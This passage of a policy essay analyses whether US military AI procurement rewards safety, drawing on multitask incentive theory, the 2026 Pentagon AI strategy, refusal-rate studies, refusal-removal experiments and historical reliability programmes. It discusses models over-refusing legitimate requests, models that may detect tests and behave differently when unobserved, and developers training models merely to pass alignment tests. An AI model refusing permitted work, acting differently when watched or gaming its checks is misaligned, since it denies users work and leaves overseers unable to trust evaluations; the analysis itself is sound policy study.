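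The model also implies that the effect might be small. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was worth at most about 1 percent of the company's run-rate revenue. If β rose by 1 percent and *k* were 0.5, unmeasured safety would fall from about 0.667 to 0.66. If *k* were −0.5, it would rise by a similarly small amount. The military would have a large effect only if its endorsement changed what other customers reward, or if the developer built a separate military model with the Pentagon as its main customer.

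A buyer that cared about unmeasured safety could also reward measured effort less. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, if risk is ignored, the best reward equals the value of measured effort minus *k* times the value of unmeasured effort. If both are worth 1 to the buyer and *k* is 0.5, the buyer should pay 0.5, whereas a buyer that places no value on unmeasured safety should pay 1. The Pentagon would bear only part of the damage from a misaligned model, so it has reason to value alignment less than the public does.

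Developers can change *k*. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the first set does not draw effort away from the second. A developer could do this with a separate safety team that has its own budget. That would reduce competition for staff, but the two teams would still share computing power and a release date.

### What the January 2026 strategy rewards

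The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January is the most detailed guide to the Pentagon's priorities. It is a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth to senior leaders, and most of its measures concern speed and use. Hegseth wrote that the military must "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Cycle time is how long it takes to develop a system, put it into use and improve it.

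He named seven priority projects and ordered monthly reports on how quickly each was putting AI into service. One is GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Errors would be far more serious in Agent Network than in GenAI.mil, but the reports must track the same kind of speed for both.

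Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to measure how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission, and said that future resource decisions would rest mainly on those figures. Measuring mission impact could reward reliability, since a system that often fails should contribute little. Usage is a poorer guide to reliability, because people abandon a tool when they notice its mistakes but may keep using one whose mistakes look like good work. Usage is also easier to count than mission impact. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that an official was citing more than 800,000 users within about a month of GenAI.mil's launch.

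Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The deadline leaves the Pentagon little time for its own tests, so the military would have to rely more on the developer's. It does not directly shorten the developer's testing, because the 30 days start only when the model is public. But if a developer held a model back for further testing, its older model might lose a contract to a rival's newer one.

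The safety case for the deadline is strongest for failures that users can see. Hegseth wrote that new models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and if he is right, soldiers who must use last year's model will suffer failures that developers have already fixed. He also wanted teams to try systems in the field and collect feedback within days, which could expose problems that laboratory tests miss.

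Two passages in the memo sound worse for safety, but both are ambiguous. In one, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He may have meant the alignment of AI models or, as the word is often used in large organizations, agreement among the Pentagon's many offices. If he meant AI models, he was telling his staff to accept the danger that unmeasured safety work is supposed to reduce.

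In the other passage, Hegseth called for an end to "blockers" and listed areas that included data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The sentence could mean that testing is a blocker or that something is blocking the tests. Either way, the monthly Barrier Removal Board he created can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board's name suggests that it is expected to grant waivers, and he gave it no duty to add missing tests.

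The memo does set one standard for model behavior. The AI office had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which Hegseth also made a primary criterion for purchases. He worried that "ideological 'tuning'" could stop a model from answering truthfully. A good benchmark of truthfulness would reward a quality that matters for safety, but an official could also label a developer's safety training ideological. The memo requires no comparable benchmark for whether a model deceives its users, exceeds its instructions, or behaves differently when nobody is watching.

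Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises contractors, took the message to be about speed and compliance. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it told clients that the Pentagon might choose suppliers by how often they update their models, how well the models perform, and whether they support all lawful military uses. The firm expected tension with the safeguards companies normally apply to commercial customers. It also expected the Pentagon to keep its strict cybersecurity standards, so suppliers would still have to meet some safety requirements.

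The Pentagon has not always moved as fast as Hegseth wanted. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reported his 12 January announcement that military networks would get Grok, but the model did not reach GenAI.mil until the end of August. The delay shows that a deadline in a memo may not be met in practice, though it does not show that the Pentagon spent those months testing.

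In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the Pentagon is paying AI developers a bonus for finishing early. Whether that is dangerous depends on how well the Pentagon can inspect their work.

### The testing rules that remain

The most demanding rules apply to weapons. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons with autonomous functions must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic tests that give enough confidence that they will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to them. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from its operator.

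Senior officials must also approve most weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles. A weapon needs a new review if the Pentagon later makes substantial changes to its algorithms or mission. For a developer whose model steers such a weapon, the Pentagon is close to the buyer that the hopeful argument describes, one that will not accept the product until someone has tested it under realistic conditions.

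The directive also incorporates ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The closest it comes to requiring alignment is the principle called "governable," under which AI systems must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to shut them down if they misbehave.

But the directive covers few of the uses for which the Pentagon now buys language models. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, and any system that is not a weapon. A model that writes intelligence summaries falls outside it, even if an officer uses one of them to choose a target. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive contains no specific protocols for testing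 AI.

The directive is also less strict than its reputation suggests. According to Lawfare, it determines which weapons need extra review but does not ban any type of weapon. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for an urgent military need. Because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, Hegseth's new board may also be able to waive parts of it.

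The January strategy left the directive in place. Defense One noted that Hegseth did not mention AI ethics but also did not explicitly cancel the longstanding preference for human control, so commanders could interpret it differently. In June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. An annual review could add the missing tests for language models, or it could loosen the rules as demand for autonomous weapons grows. That demand is growing. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that its planners had deadlines to meet.

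NSPM-11 also shows what the government means by "controllable". According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent a supplier from disabling or degrading an important system without federal approval. Commanders have good reason to want this, since they can't rely on a tool that might stop working during a battle. But The Next Web points out that the rule applies even if the developer has safety concerns about how the military is using its model. A developer that discovers after delivery that its model deceives users will need the government's permission to withdraw it.

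The memorandum directly penalizes some safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal adds that this applies to companies with a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum, and that agencies can grant waivers for up to a year. In the multitask model, such a penalty reduces γ, the developer's reward for safety work that the buyer does not pay for. If γ fell from 1 to 0.75 while β stayed at 1, unmeasured safety would fall from 2 to 1.67, even when the two kinds of work help each other. The hopeful argument's assumption that the buyer will at worst ignore these safeguards therefore does not always hold.

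### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Reliability and safety conflict most clearly over refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes models for the military, tried to measure how much of a problem refusals are for soldiers. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 percent of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 4.2 percent, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 39.2 percent, and xAI's Grok 4 42.1 percent. Among the public models, China's DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 percent.

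These figures do not measure how often a model refuses ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals. The researchers also tested public versions of the models, all of which now have successors. Their employer sells an alternative to these models. Still, a model that answers one in 25 legitimate questions on a subject is of little use to people who work on it.

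A contract document shows that the Pentagon hoped to solve this with models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a revised version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, released in response to a freedom of information request. The work OpenAI would do for the Pentagon includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the agreement defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

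OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesman Nate Evans said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The agreement for classified work that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

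Outsiders cannot check which version is final, but OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals. If the account is correct, a developer could reject such a request in early 2026 and keep its contract. OpenAI did this in private, while Anthropic lost its agreement the same month after a public dispute about any-lawful-use terms.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal rates" probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have meant a model that recognizes legitimate military questions. As a target, it does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. A developer could meet it by teaching the model to judge requests better or by removing its ability to refuse, and removing that ability is likely to be cheaper. A contract that paid for fewer mistaken refusals, and required a check that the model still made the justified ones,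 would reward better judgment.

Models can apparently be trained to judge requests better. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces some mistaken refusals to the stock sentences used in safety training, such as an apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help. A model that repeatedly sees the same sentence after a word like "kill" or "shoot" can learn to react to the word instead of the request. When the researchers attached the stock refusal to a single keyword, the model became less willing to answer questions containing that word, but not other questions. Models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful, without the stock refusal, made fewer mistaken refusals. This is an example of a negative *k*, since better safety training also makes the model more useful to a soldier.

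### What else changes when a model refuses less

Removing refusals outright can have side effects. FitzGerald and colleagues edited the weights of their own model, EdgeRunner 20B, to suppress refusals and then tested its performance on other tasks. Before the edit, it answered only 3 percent of the veterans' questions. The table shows how progressively stronger edits changed its scores relative to the original model.

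| Questions answered | Average on military tasks | Average on general tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% | −7.6% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. The first row matters most for procurement. There, the model answered 13 times as many of the veterans' questions as before and its military scores hardly changed, but its TruthfulQA score had already dropped. A buyer that tested only military tasks would have concluded that the edit had done no harm.

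Stronger edits also damaged the skills the military wanted. At the highest answer rate in the table, scores on three tests of combat medicine fell by 8 to 13 percent. The researchers found that, in the new mistakes, the model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often. They concluded that such edits are only a stopgap and recommended training military models without examples of refusals from the start. That might avoid the damage, but they did not test it. They also wrote that military models should keep many other safety behaviors and lose only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission.

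Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves on tasks it never refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two open models, one each from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with versions that someone else had edited to remove refusals. Each model used the same reports to predict whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over a series of 18 weeks. The outcomes were close to random, so a consistent difference between the versions would reflect a change in inclination rather than skill. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing.

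The edited versions were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to admit the weaknesses of their predictions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Gemma and rose for Qwen, so the change was not predictable without measuring it.

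An intelligence officer would want to know about a shift like this, because a more hopeful assessment with fewer warnings could affect a decision even if every fact in it is correct. But Fafuła's edited models still followed instructions and returned answers in the right format every time, so they would have passed a basic reliability test.

The study covered one task, in Polish, and both edited versions came from the same source. Like FitzGerald and colleagues, Fafuła edited small open models, not the flagship models that frontier developers sell to the Pentagon. OpenAI or Google would probably reduce refusals in their flagship models through further training instead of editing the weights directly. Training is gentler in principle, but it can also change more than one trait at once. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained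 to sound warmer became less reliable. The training also changed how often the models refused, though not in a consistent direction. On one set of medical questions, refusals by a large Llama model fell from 633 to 50, while those by a Mistral model rose from 60 to 91.

On this evidence, making a model refuse less can change how truthful and optimistic it is and how much doubt it expresses, and the buyer's own tests may miss the change. No one has published a comparison of the military versions of frontier models with the commercial ones, so how much this affects the military versions is unknown.

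### Too unreliable for autonomous weapons

In one important case, the developer, not the military, insisted on reliability. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons, mainly because Amodei said frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company would not knowingly provide a product that put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine.

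The Pentagon turned down Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability and ended its agreement with the company. That is difficult to reconcile with the argument that the military's demand for reliability makes models safer. If the military rewarded developers for being careful, one would expect it to favor a supplier that warned about a dangerous product and offered to help improve it.

The Pentagon could answer that it never asked for an unreliable weapon and only wanted to decide for itself when a weapon is ready. Directive 3000.09 requires tests before anyone can use a weapon, and the Pentagon could argue that a supplier's opinion is a poor substitute for them, especially when the supplier has not seen the weapon. This defense depends on the quality of the tests, and the directive's lack of specific protocols for AI weakens it.

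Amodei's objection based on models' error rate will also stop applying once that rate is low enough, and models are improving quickly. He gave another reason that might last longer, which is that autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot exercise the "critical judgment" of professional troops. That judgment includes recognizing unlawful orders and refusing to carry them out, and a weapon does not gain this ability by always hitting the target it is given.

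### Reliable models that are not aligned

A model that never refuses can be highly reliable, even when its user asks for something illegal. A misaligned model can be reliable too, since it may complete every task while taking steps that nobody authorized.

Ordinary acceptance tests are better at finding unreliable models than misaligned ones. To test reliability, the Pentagon can give a model a thousand old intelligence reports and count how many important facts it misses. Alignment is harder to test, because a model may recognize the test and behave differently during it. Holmstrom and Milgrom would treat alignment as a task the buyer measures with great error. In their theory, such a task gets less effort when the buyer pays generously for another that competes with it.

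The military version of a model may also be separate from the commercial one. The hopeful argument depends on improvements spreading from military work to every product, which is most likely if all customers use the same model. Holland & Knight suggested that contractors might need different products for the Pentagon and for everyone else, and Anthropic already had a separate government model, Claude Gov. Separation protects commercial customers from a model that rarely refuses, but it also makes them less likely to benefit from the Pentagon's testing. The developer could still apply what it learned, such as a better method for finding errors, to its commercial model if secrecy rules allow.

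The Pentagon could measure more of alignment. The "governable" principle already implies some tests. A contract could pay a developer to show that its model stops when told to, stays within its permissions, and reports when it has failed at a task. Evaluators could check whether the model behaves the same way when cues suggest that nobody is watching. In the multitask model, these tests would move part of *u* into *m*, and the buyer's payments would then encourage it.

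Such alignment tests would tempt a developer with a Pentagon contract at stake to train its model until it passed them, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case from 1989, when a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. To prevent such training, the Pentagon would need to keep some tests secret from the developer and replace them often, which would take longer than a 30-day deadline allows.

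## Earlier military buyers that demanded reliability

Long before it bought AI, the US military asked suppliers for products more dependable than most civilian customers would pay for. Makers of electronic components and submarines largely delivered them. Computer companies also built a few highly secure systems in the 1980s, but most gave up because the government bought so few of them. The military had good reason to fear failure in all three cases, so its concern alone cannot explain the different results.

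### Components for the Minuteman missile

The Air Force kept its Minuteman nuclear missiles in underground silos, ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Much of the electronics had to run continuously, perhaps for years, because gyroscopes and similar parts took hours to warm up. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (1960) reported that the program wanted components about 100 times as reliable as existing ones.

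An example shows why the target was so high. Suppose a computer needs all 5,000 of its components, and each fails on average once in 10 million hours. The computer will fail about every 2,000 hours, or 83 days. With components 100 times as reliable, it will run for nearly 23 years between failures.

Nobody could confirm such a low failure rate just by testing finished parts. If a set of parts runs for a combined *T* hours without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/*T* per hour with 95 percent confidence. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, equivalent to running about 340,000 parts for a year. Suppliers therefore had to learn why parts failed and change how they made them.

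In its proposal to the Air Force, Autonetics, which built the Minuteman missile's guidance system, planned to station its own specialists at every component maker's plant to observe procedures. The Air Force was therefore paying for better manufacturing as well as for parts. Engineers at the computer company Univac, which later worked on Minuteman III, used a similar approach. In recollections published by the VIP Club, an association of former employees, they describe tapping diodes during electrical tests to find loose particles inside the casing that could cause a short circuit. Screening for Minuteman was even stricter. The engineers also recall that when they found the cause of a failure, they told the supplier and helped it improve the part instead of dropping it.

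Fairchild Semiconductor, which supplied transistors for the first Minuteman, had the same trouble with loose particles. Its physicist Jean Hoerni solved the problem with the planar process, which leaves a protective layer of silicon oxide over the most sensitive parts of a transistor. The process became the basis for manufacturing integrated circuits, which combine many components on one piece of silicon, and so spread to civilian electronics. Hoerni had written down the idea in 1957, before Fairchild had any Minuteman business, but the Air Force gave Fairchild a strong reason to develop it.

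Other reliability work helped civilian customers less. When Fairchild made integrated circuits for NASA's Apollo spacecraft, it needed separate production lines to meet the program's standards. Suppliers also ran the circuits before delivery so that weak ones would fail early. This test, called burn-in, typically rejected only 1 or 2 percent of the circuits, and suppliers needed no major new process. Most of the extra effort went into confirming that the circuits were already good, which was valuable to astronauts but did not improve the circuits in commercial computers.

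Government buyers could influence the industry's main production methods because at first they were almost the only customers. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the military and related agencies such as NASA bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, at an average price of about $50. Their share fell to 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968, when the average price was $2.33. The early orders let companies such as Texas Instruments, which supplied circuits for Minuteman II, gain production experience before civilian customers were ready to buy.

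### Submarine safety after the Thresher

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) summarizes the findings of the Navy's inquiry and congressional hearings. The most probable cause was a failed pipe in a seawater system, which flooded the engine room. That December the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE.

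Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, defines the purpose of the Navy's SUBSAFE program as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can control and recover from flooding. The program does not try to make the submarine's weapons or sonar more reliable, so the Navy can set very demanding rules for the parts that matter to flooding without applying them to everything on board.

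The shipyard must keep records for those parts showing where the material came from, who did the work, and how the parts performed in tests. The Navy certifies the submarine near the end of its roughly five-year construction, after auditors have checked the evidence. Audits and scheduled inspections continue for the rest of the submarine's life. Anyone who opens a certified system for repairs must document the work and show that the system still meets the rules, a procedure called re-entry control.

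The Navy also separates safety from cost and schedule. One office has authority over the program's technical requirements, and the managers responsible for delivering a submarine on time work in other offices and cannot waive those requirements on their own. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan headed the technical office when he described this arrangement to Congress (Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Morton Thiokol had no such separation when its managers approved the Challenger launch.

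The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and it has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. According to the Navy, no certified submarine has been lost. SUBSAFE does not account for all of this improvement, because many of the earlier submarines were primitive, and design and training have also improved. But Thresher was among the Navy's most modern submarines when it sank, so modern design alone was not enough to prevent losses.

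The Navy was in an unusually strong position to insist on this. Shipyards could not sell nuclear submarines to anyone else, and the Navy could not replace an uncertified one with a faster commercial model. Because these submarines had no commercial market, few of the benefits reached civilian products. But Congress took an interest in the methods when it was looking for ways to make NASA safer, and Sullivan testified to the House Science Committee a few months after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart.

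### Falsified tests at the Bradken foundry

Even SUBSAFE depended on suppliers' honesty. Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast steel parts for submarine hulls. The Navy required the steel to be strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. According to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry spent 30 years producing castings that often failed its own laboratory tests. Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, changed the results to hide the failures. The Justice Department counted more than 240 batches with false results.

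The fraud affected nearly half of the steel that Bradken made for Navy submarines, according to The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*. The company discovered the fraud in 2017. Foundry Management & Technology's *Bradken Admits Defective Castings, Falsified Tests* reported that prosecutors found no evidence that management had known earlier. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims, and prosecutors agreed to drop a criminal charge against the company after three years if it met their conditions. Thomas pleaded guilty to fraud and received a prison sentence.

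An auditor who checks only whether the paperwork is complete will not catch this kind of fraud, because a false result looks the same as a true one. Retesting the steel would probably have exposed it. If 45 percent of batches were below standard, an independent laboratory testing five at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad batch. The Navy had a clear standard, a strong interest in safety and a supplier that depended on its business, but it still took three decades to discover that the tests were false.

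No certified submarine sank because of the castings. The Navy's other inspections and generous safety margins may have prevented a disaster, or the hulls may never have faced conditions in which the weak steel would fail. Either way, the case is a warning against relying on AI developers' own test results, as the Pentagon's 30-day deadline encourages.

### The secure computers that few agencies bought

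By the late 1960s the military wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer without seeing secrets they were not cleared for. A panel of experts concluded that no existing system could allow this safely. After years of research, the Pentagon tried to get the computer industry to solve the problem. In 1983 it published criteria, which became known as the Orange Book, for grading the security of commercial systems. A center at the National Security Agency would evaluate products, and the Pentagon expected agencies to buy those with high grades.

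*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is an insider's account. Steven Lipner reviewed the criteria before they were published and later managed a project at Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, to earn the top grade. He canceled that project, so he is partly explaining his own decision.

Grades B1 and above required mandatory access control, meaning rules that users could not override. Someone with a Secret clearance could not open a Top Secret file. A program that had read a file could write only to files classified at least as high. Without this rule, a malicious program run by someone with a high clearance could copy Top Secret text into an unclassified file. The grades above B1 mainly required stronger evidence that the rules worked.

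| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Stricter access controls and a log of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical methods to show that the design follows the model | 4 |

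The NSA's staff expected companies to start with C2 or B1 and move up to higher ratings as demand grew. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's count were at B2 or higher, and several of those covered new versions of the same products.

#### Why Digital canceled its system

Digital began planning a secure virtual machine monitor for its VAX computers in 1981. The monitor would let several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. A prototype was running by 1984, but full field tests at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. The tests went well, and the developers believed the system could earn an A1 rating. Lipner canceled it in 1990 because he thought it would have too few buyers to be profitable. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws lessons from its design, so the engineering was still useful after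 the product was canceled.

By 1990 the system was out of date. It ran on computers slower than Digital's newest models and near the end of their time on the market. To finish sooner, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the common standard for local networks, and potential customers complained. Many organizations were also replacing shared computers with workstations for individual users. Digital planned to fix these problems, but it doubted that sales would cover the cost.

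Government evaluation made such delays worse. The NSA's center was completing only about five evaluations a year by 1990, according to *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of a 1991 National Academies study. Many evaluators had little experience with complex systems. Products often had successors by the time they received their grades. Blacker, a secure network system whose development began in 1984, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

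The companies and the evaluators also disagreed about what the Orange Book meant. For example, it required access controls on "named objects", and they argued about whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange data. Evaluators demanded detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 products, and companies hired people to write documents that their own developers never used. The evaluators could reasonably reply that they could not vouch for a system they did not understand. But companies could not predict how much work it would take to earn a grade.

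Export rules created further uncertainty because the government had to approve each foreign sale of a system rated B3 or A1. Lipner expected this to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The National Academies found that officials had granted every application in the previous three years, about 15 a year. The rules therefore did damage mainly by delaying sales and discouraging companies from attempting them. A multinational company might not buy a system at all if it was unsure it could use it in every office.

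These obstacles would have mattered less if American agencies had bought the systems. The National Academies' committee examined 30 government requests for proposals from 1989, 10 of them from the Pentagon. Only 13 cited the government's security standards, and five had no security requirements. In one case, the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no available product met it. Agencies that were supposed to buy rated products often chose whichever available product did the job and worked with their existing equipment.

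Honeywell had similar trouble with SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. The company sold fewer than 30 and never broke even on it. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so it decided not to aim for A1 again.

The low sales made secure systems expensive, because few customers shared the cost of development and evaluation. High prices and old technology then gave agencies more reason to buy ordinary systems. Mandatory access control also got in the way of normal work. In a Navy experiment with secure messaging, a system that followed the rules strictly was almost unusable, because people often need to combine and forward information with different classifications. Users saw a blocked message as a fault in the product, much as users of AI models now see a refusal.

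#### What the criteria did achieve

The NSA had more success with a modest goal. In 1987 the government ordered agencies and contractors that handled sensitive information on shared computers to use C2 systems by 1992. Most major companies responded by having their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and ordinary customers got the same features. The requirement's effect is still unclear, because Lipner thinks companies might have added the features anyway.

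A grade also turned out to be a poor measure of how well a product resisted attack. In the late 1990s, when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software, evaluated products did no better than others. By 2014 the American successor to the NSA's program had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. This evidence shows that companies could satisfy the evaluators without making their products much safer. Most evaluated products had modest grades, however, so an A1 system might still have been hard to break into.

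### When a supplier can count on orders

The NSA did better with a secure telephone called the STU-III. Five companies competed to design it, three made it, and the first phones were ready less than three years after the contract award. The price of a secure phone fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000. According to the National Academies' study, the Pentagon bought several thousand in 1990, most of them to lend to contractors, because a secure phone is useful only if the person at the other end has one too. The manufacturers had orders from their customer, while Digital had to rely on predictions of what agencies would want.

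Broader evidence suggests that the prospect of such orders affects what companies invest in. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion in US government contracts to publicly traded companies. Some contracts pay for research and development, and if the result is good, the government may award the company the production contract without asking competitors to bid. The economists found that companies with government research contracts also invested more in their own scientific research, apparently to improve their chances of winning the production work.

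This could simply mean that the government gives research contracts to companies that already do a lot of research. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022), an earlier version of the study, addresses this problem by looking at changes in contract funding that a single company was unlikely to have caused, such as windfalls that Congress gave to particular agencies and the shift in government priorities after the Cold War. If contracts affect companies' research, the companies more exposed to these changes should respond more strongly. The 2022 version covers 4,520 companies from 1980 to 2015, using scientific publications to measure research and patents to measure later development.

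The effect depends on the link between research and production contracts. Belenzon and Cioaca report in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* that the effect weakened as the government increasingly awarded the two separately. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) similarly links the value of research contracts to later production contracts, but only when the government awarded the production work without competition to companies that were large or could make the product themselves.

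Frontier developers could fit this pattern, since they are large and run the models they develop. The law also allows the Pentagon to follow a successful prototype agreement with a production contract without a new competition. But the Pentagon now wants to be able to switch suppliers easily, so a developer considering an expensive safety project cannot be confident the Pentagon will still be buying its model when the project is finished.

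A guaranteed order would not by itself make AI safer, either. The studies measure research, not safety, and a developer could spend the same money on making its models more capable. A supplier that is sure of keeping its customer may also become careless, as Congress's auditors feared at Morton Thiokol. The guarantee would have to depend on the supplier passing tests it does not control.

### Whether demand could work the same way for AI

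In the Minuteman program and SUBSAFE, the military buyer could define failure, checked its suppliers' work, and had no quicker substitute for the product it was waiting for. AI models meet these conditions to different degrees.

Ordinary errors are easier to count in AI models than in missile components. By the same statistical rule that applied to transistors, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Computers can run that many tests quickly if someone has written good ones. But the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. It may not, because models, unlike transistors, can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

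Minuteman's engineers could also open a failed part, find a loose particle and change the process that had left it there. AI researchers often cannot trace a model's mistake to a cause inside the model. They can retrain the model on similar cases, but that may fix only the cases they thought of. The demand for reliability is therefore likely to reduce common errors faster than rare ones, and to do less for alignment.

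Independent checking should be easier than it was at Bradken. If the Pentagon has a copy of a model, it can repeat the developer's tests on that exact version without having to cut up a casting. The checks would have to continue after delivery, because every update could change how the model behaves. A version of re-entry control could require new tests whenever a developer retrains a model or changes its filters. Automated testing would be much faster than the NSA's evaluations, so developers could avoid the long delays that hurt Digital.

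The greatest obstacle is that the Pentagon favors the newest models, so a developer that spent an extra year on testing would risk ending up like Digital, with a well-tested but outdated product. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring slow, thorough certification only for a few dangerous uses, such as choosing targets, and giving office staff new models quickly. SUBSAFE similarly covers only flooding and leaves the rest of the submarine to ordinary rules.

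The Pentagon is also a far smaller customer for AI than it was for early integrated circuits. Lipner argued that the Orange Book failed because the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. The Pentagon could probably still get developers to add inexpensive safeguards to every model, as it got computer companies to add C2 features. For something as costly as an A1 system, it would have to pay much more of the cost itself and commit to buying the result.

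## What ties to government add to safety work

A government can teach developers something even if it buys too little to change how they build their models. Governments keep secret much of what they know about nuclear weapons, foreign hackers and enemy tactics, and a developer without that knowledge may not recognize a dangerous answer when its model gives one. Officials who can examine a model before its release also gain time to prepare for what it can do, for example by repairing software flaws that it could help criminals find.

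Neither benefit requires a large contract. They may not require a contract at all, in which case defense revenue deserves little credit for them.

### What the 2025 agreements provide

According to contracts obtained by The Intercept, one purpose of the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats is to inform the "development / release of technologies". A developer that learned how a hostile intelligence service was using chatbots could add a filter against that use or hold back a release. But the briefings may also cover the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, which are more useful for sales than for safety work.

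The Pentagon's test datasets could expose errors on military tasks that public tests miss. But if a developer trained a model on the same data, the model's scores would rise without showing how well it handles new problems. Anthropic planned to train its prototypes further on Pentagon data, so the training data would have to exclude the test questions.

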